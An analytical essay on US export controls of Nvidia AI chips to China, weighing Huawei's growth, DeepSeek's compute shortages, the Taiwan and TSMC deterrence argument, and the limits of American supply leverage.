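McGuire thought China's refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips. This reading was reasonable in December 2025, since Trump had just offered the H200, but it became less convincing when China kept most of the H200s out too. Chinese officials may have been holding out for Blackwell chips, but protecting Huawei's market explains both refusals more simply. By April 2026 even Lutnick accepted this explanation, blaming the lack of H200 sales on Chinese officials who wanted to keep investment "focused on their own domestic industry", according to BGR's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Claims The Company Now Has 'Zero Percent'*.

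Refusing, however, leaves the H200s in Hong Kong idle. Counterpoint Research suggested a compromise in which companies train models on Nvidia's chips and run them on Chinese ones, and the government adopted a very similar policy in July 2026. The firm also expected access to the H200 to speed up Chinese designers' work by giving them a chip to outperform, rather than make China dependent.

China has still come to depend on foreign chips to some extent. The Chinese government doesn't punish the sale of smuggled chips inside the country, and it objected when the United States restricted chip rentals. It seems willing to accept foreign chips for training, where Chinese ones are weakest, as long as Chinese companies get most of the market for running models. This dependence may last for years, but it doesn't keep money away from Huawei, which Nvidia's argument requires it to do.

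### Did Chinese chipmakers grow faster under bans?

Huang called the controls "a failure" in May 2025 because they had given Chinese companies energy and government support, according to Macao News' *Nvidia’s boss says US chip controls have made Chinese tech stronger* (2025). Three shipment counts from the market research firm IDC are a rough test of his claim. The first two come from Webull's *IDC* and Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market*, and the third comes from Baptista and Pan's *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*.

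| Period | Nvidia's main legal chips | Shipped by Chinese designers | Share of all shipments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A800 and H800, until October | Over 200,000 | 14% |
| 2025 | H20, until April | 1.65 million | 41% |
| First half of 2026 | No H200s delivered yet | About 940,000 (five largest designers) | 47% |

Chinese designers grew quickly after the controls began. If bans caused this growth, Huawei should have grown fastest when Nvidia could sell least, but its record doesn't show this. Patel and colleagues counted 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, when Nvidia could sell the H20 freely all year. That was more than twice what all Chinese designers had shipped in 2023. They expected growth of 59% in 2025, the year of the H20 ban. In the first half of 2026, when few H20s and no H200s arrived, IDC's figures imply growth of up to 90% on a year earlier.

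The supply of parts explains this pattern at least as well as American sales policy does. Huawei could not have shipped so many chips without its TSMC dies and its stockpile of foreign memory, however much its customers wanted to buy. The Chinese government had also been financing a domestic chip industry long before 2022.

A ban probably helps Huawei more through prices than through volume. Huawei sells nearly everything it can make, so competition from the H200 would mainly have forced it to charge less. The price of its 950DT has risen 60%, though some of the increase covers more expensive memory. The rest can pay for research and new factories, but those will take years to produce results.

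Bans also push developers to learn Huawei's software. In April 2026 DIGITIMES named low manufacturing yields, an unstable supply of high-bandwidth memory and the dominance of Nvidia's CUDA software as the main limits on Chinese AI chips. A ban on Nvidia's chips directly weakens only CUDA's dominance. If Nvidia's chips had been plentiful, Huawei would probably have had less help of the kind DeepSeek gave when it worked to run its V4 model on Huawei's Ascend chips.

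Huang's argument is stronger for weak chips. Nvidia's shipments to China fell by 44%, or about 530,000 chips, in the first half of 2026. If those had all been H20s, they would have provided about 80,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei's increase of up to 270,000 chips provided more than that, even if all were its older 910Bs. Huawei could therefore replace the H20s' computing power, though not necessarily their fast memory. It could not have replaced an equal number of H200s.

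Huang has exaggerated the loss, however. He said in May 2026 that Nvidia's share in China was practically zero, but IDC put it at 34% for the first half of the year. He probably meant advanced data-centre chips, and IDC did not specify which products it counted. Some of the 678,000 Nvidia chips in IDC's total may have been workstation cards.

### Did scarcity slow Chinese AI developers?

ChinaTalk's *China's Weird Chip Surplus, Explained* notes that DeepSeek's chief executive had often described the company as short of computing power. McGuire cites the December 2025 technical paper on its V3.2 model as another example of DeepSeek saying this. The paper makes the fairly narrow point that V3.2 had less world knowledge than the leading American models because DeepSeek had used less computing power to train it.

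Buyers' behaviour supports developers' complaints that a shortage of chips weakens their models, even though developers have their own reasons to blame a shortage. Chinese companies paid large mark-ups for smuggled chips and ordered far more legal ones than Nvidia could deliver. DeepSeek also lost time trying and failing to train a model on Huawei's chips, reportedly at the government's insistence.

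China has had a chip shortage and idle chips at the same time, which ChinaTalk describes as a paradox. A large surplus of scattered or weak chips is little help to a developer who needs thousands of good ones in a single cluster, so DeepSeek could be short of chips even if reports of empty Chinese data centres are true.

A simple calculation shows how much delay a shortage might cause. According to McGuire, the computing power used to train a leading model has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. If a Chinese developer's computing power grows at the same rate but starts from a lower level, its delay in reaching a given amount is:

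delay in years = ln(leader's computing power ÷ developer's computing power) ÷ ln(4.2)

A developer with a quarter of the leader's computing power is about a year behind in computing power, and one with a tenth is about 19 months behind. Its models will usually lag by less, because followers can use published methods and need less trial and error. Careful engineering can also make up for some missing chips, as it did for DeepSeek's V3.

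The chip shortage has probably slowed Chinese developers, but by less than one would expect from the difference in chips. A company short of chips also has to choose between serving users and experimenting with new models, and better engineering only partly removes the need to choose.

### Would reliance on TSMC deter an attack on Taiwan?

Some people favour Chinese reliance on foreign chips for a reason unrelated to Nvidia's market share. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, is among those who argue that a China which relies on TSMC has more to lose from a war over Taiwan. The reasoning goes like this:

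1. A war or a long blockade would almost certainly stop TSMC's plants in Taiwan, which need imported fuel, chemicals and machine parts.
2. If Chinese companies get their best chips from TSMC, China loses that supply along with everyone else.
3. If the United States has already cut China off, China has much less to lose, while the American AI industry would lose most of its new chips.

The third step is the most worrying. In 2026 Chinese designers may produce less than 5% as much computing power as Nvidia, but they could overtake it if TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, lost its plants in Taiwan. A government that expected AI to decide military power might see an advantage in that loss.

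But selling chips to China would only partly change the calculation. If Chinese companies bought 1 million H200s a year, they would lose almost half of their new supply in a war, but American companies would still lose a larger share of theirs and many times as much computing power. China would be worse off than before the war but better off relative to the United States. Whether that deters an attack depends on which comparison Chinese leaders care about.

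Stopping production also does not destroy the chips already in use. At the end of 2025, the rest of the world had about ten times as much AI computing power as China contained. A war would leave that lead roughly unchanged for several years, which makes an attack less attractive than it seems from the production figures.

AI chips are also only a small part of what China would risk in a war over Taiwan. China buys many ordinary chips from Taiwan that US controls on AI chips do not cover, and it depends on sea trade that a war would disrupt. Its claim to Taiwan is much older than TSMC, and its leaders would have to weigh casualties, sanctions and the chance of fighting the United States. A government willing to accept those risks seems unlikely to be deterred by the loss of H200s.

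China's reliance on TSMC could even make an attack on Taiwan easier to prepare for, because a buyer with access to TSMC's chips can stockpile them, as Chinese companies did with high-bandwidth memory before the export controls on it. If China meets its targets for domestic chipmaking, its reliance will be a weaker deterrent by the 2030s, and the chips sold in the meantime may have strengthened its armed forces.

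China could also pressure Taiwan without starting a war. If China depended heavily on TSMC, it would have a stronger motive to threaten a blockade to make the company keep supplying it. Seizing the plants would be much less useful, because they could not run for long without foreign parts and servicing.

The argument therefore justifies some caution about cutting China off completely, but is a weak reason to sell it powerful chips. China is not completely cut off, although much of the TSMC-made computing power its companies use is in chips they already have.

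### When dependence gives leverage

A supplier has leverage if it can win concessions by threatening to cut off supply. For the threat to work, the buyer must expect the cutoff to hurt before it can find a replacement, and must believe that supply will continue if it concedes.

The United States could carry out such a threat cheaply. McGuire notes that China provided 20% to 25% of Nvidia's revenue before the controls, but licensed Hopper sales made up only about 2% of revenue in the quarter to October 2026.

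The threat would have had little effect on the Chinese government, however. Its officials had left 600,000 H200s in a warehouse, so they were unlikely to make concessions to receive more, and a cut-off would have affected only future orders. Past bans also gave China little reason to bargain. BIS justified the H20 ban by the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer, and China could not have removed that risk by changing a particular policy.

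Leverage over individual companies is more realistic, especially over those that rent chips abroad. ByteDance, for example, would immediately feel the loss of a cluster in Malaysia. BIS can license chips on conditions that a company can meet, such as excluding military users or keeping records of what it runs. Nvidia says it will require specialist cloud companies outside the United States to use a tool that verifies their chips' location, which would help BIS check such conditions. This leverage could affect how Chinese companies use the chips, but it gives the United States little influence over Chinese government policy.

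Congress may limit the president's ability to bargain with export controls. Moolenaar and Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, want export control legislation before the end of 2026, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). A ban written into law would be harder for a president to trade away, which would make the controls more predictable but less useful in negotiations.

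China has leverage of its own through rare earths. In a tacit bargain, the United States used its control over chips to protect its supplies of those metals, and in return it let China keep some access to chips.
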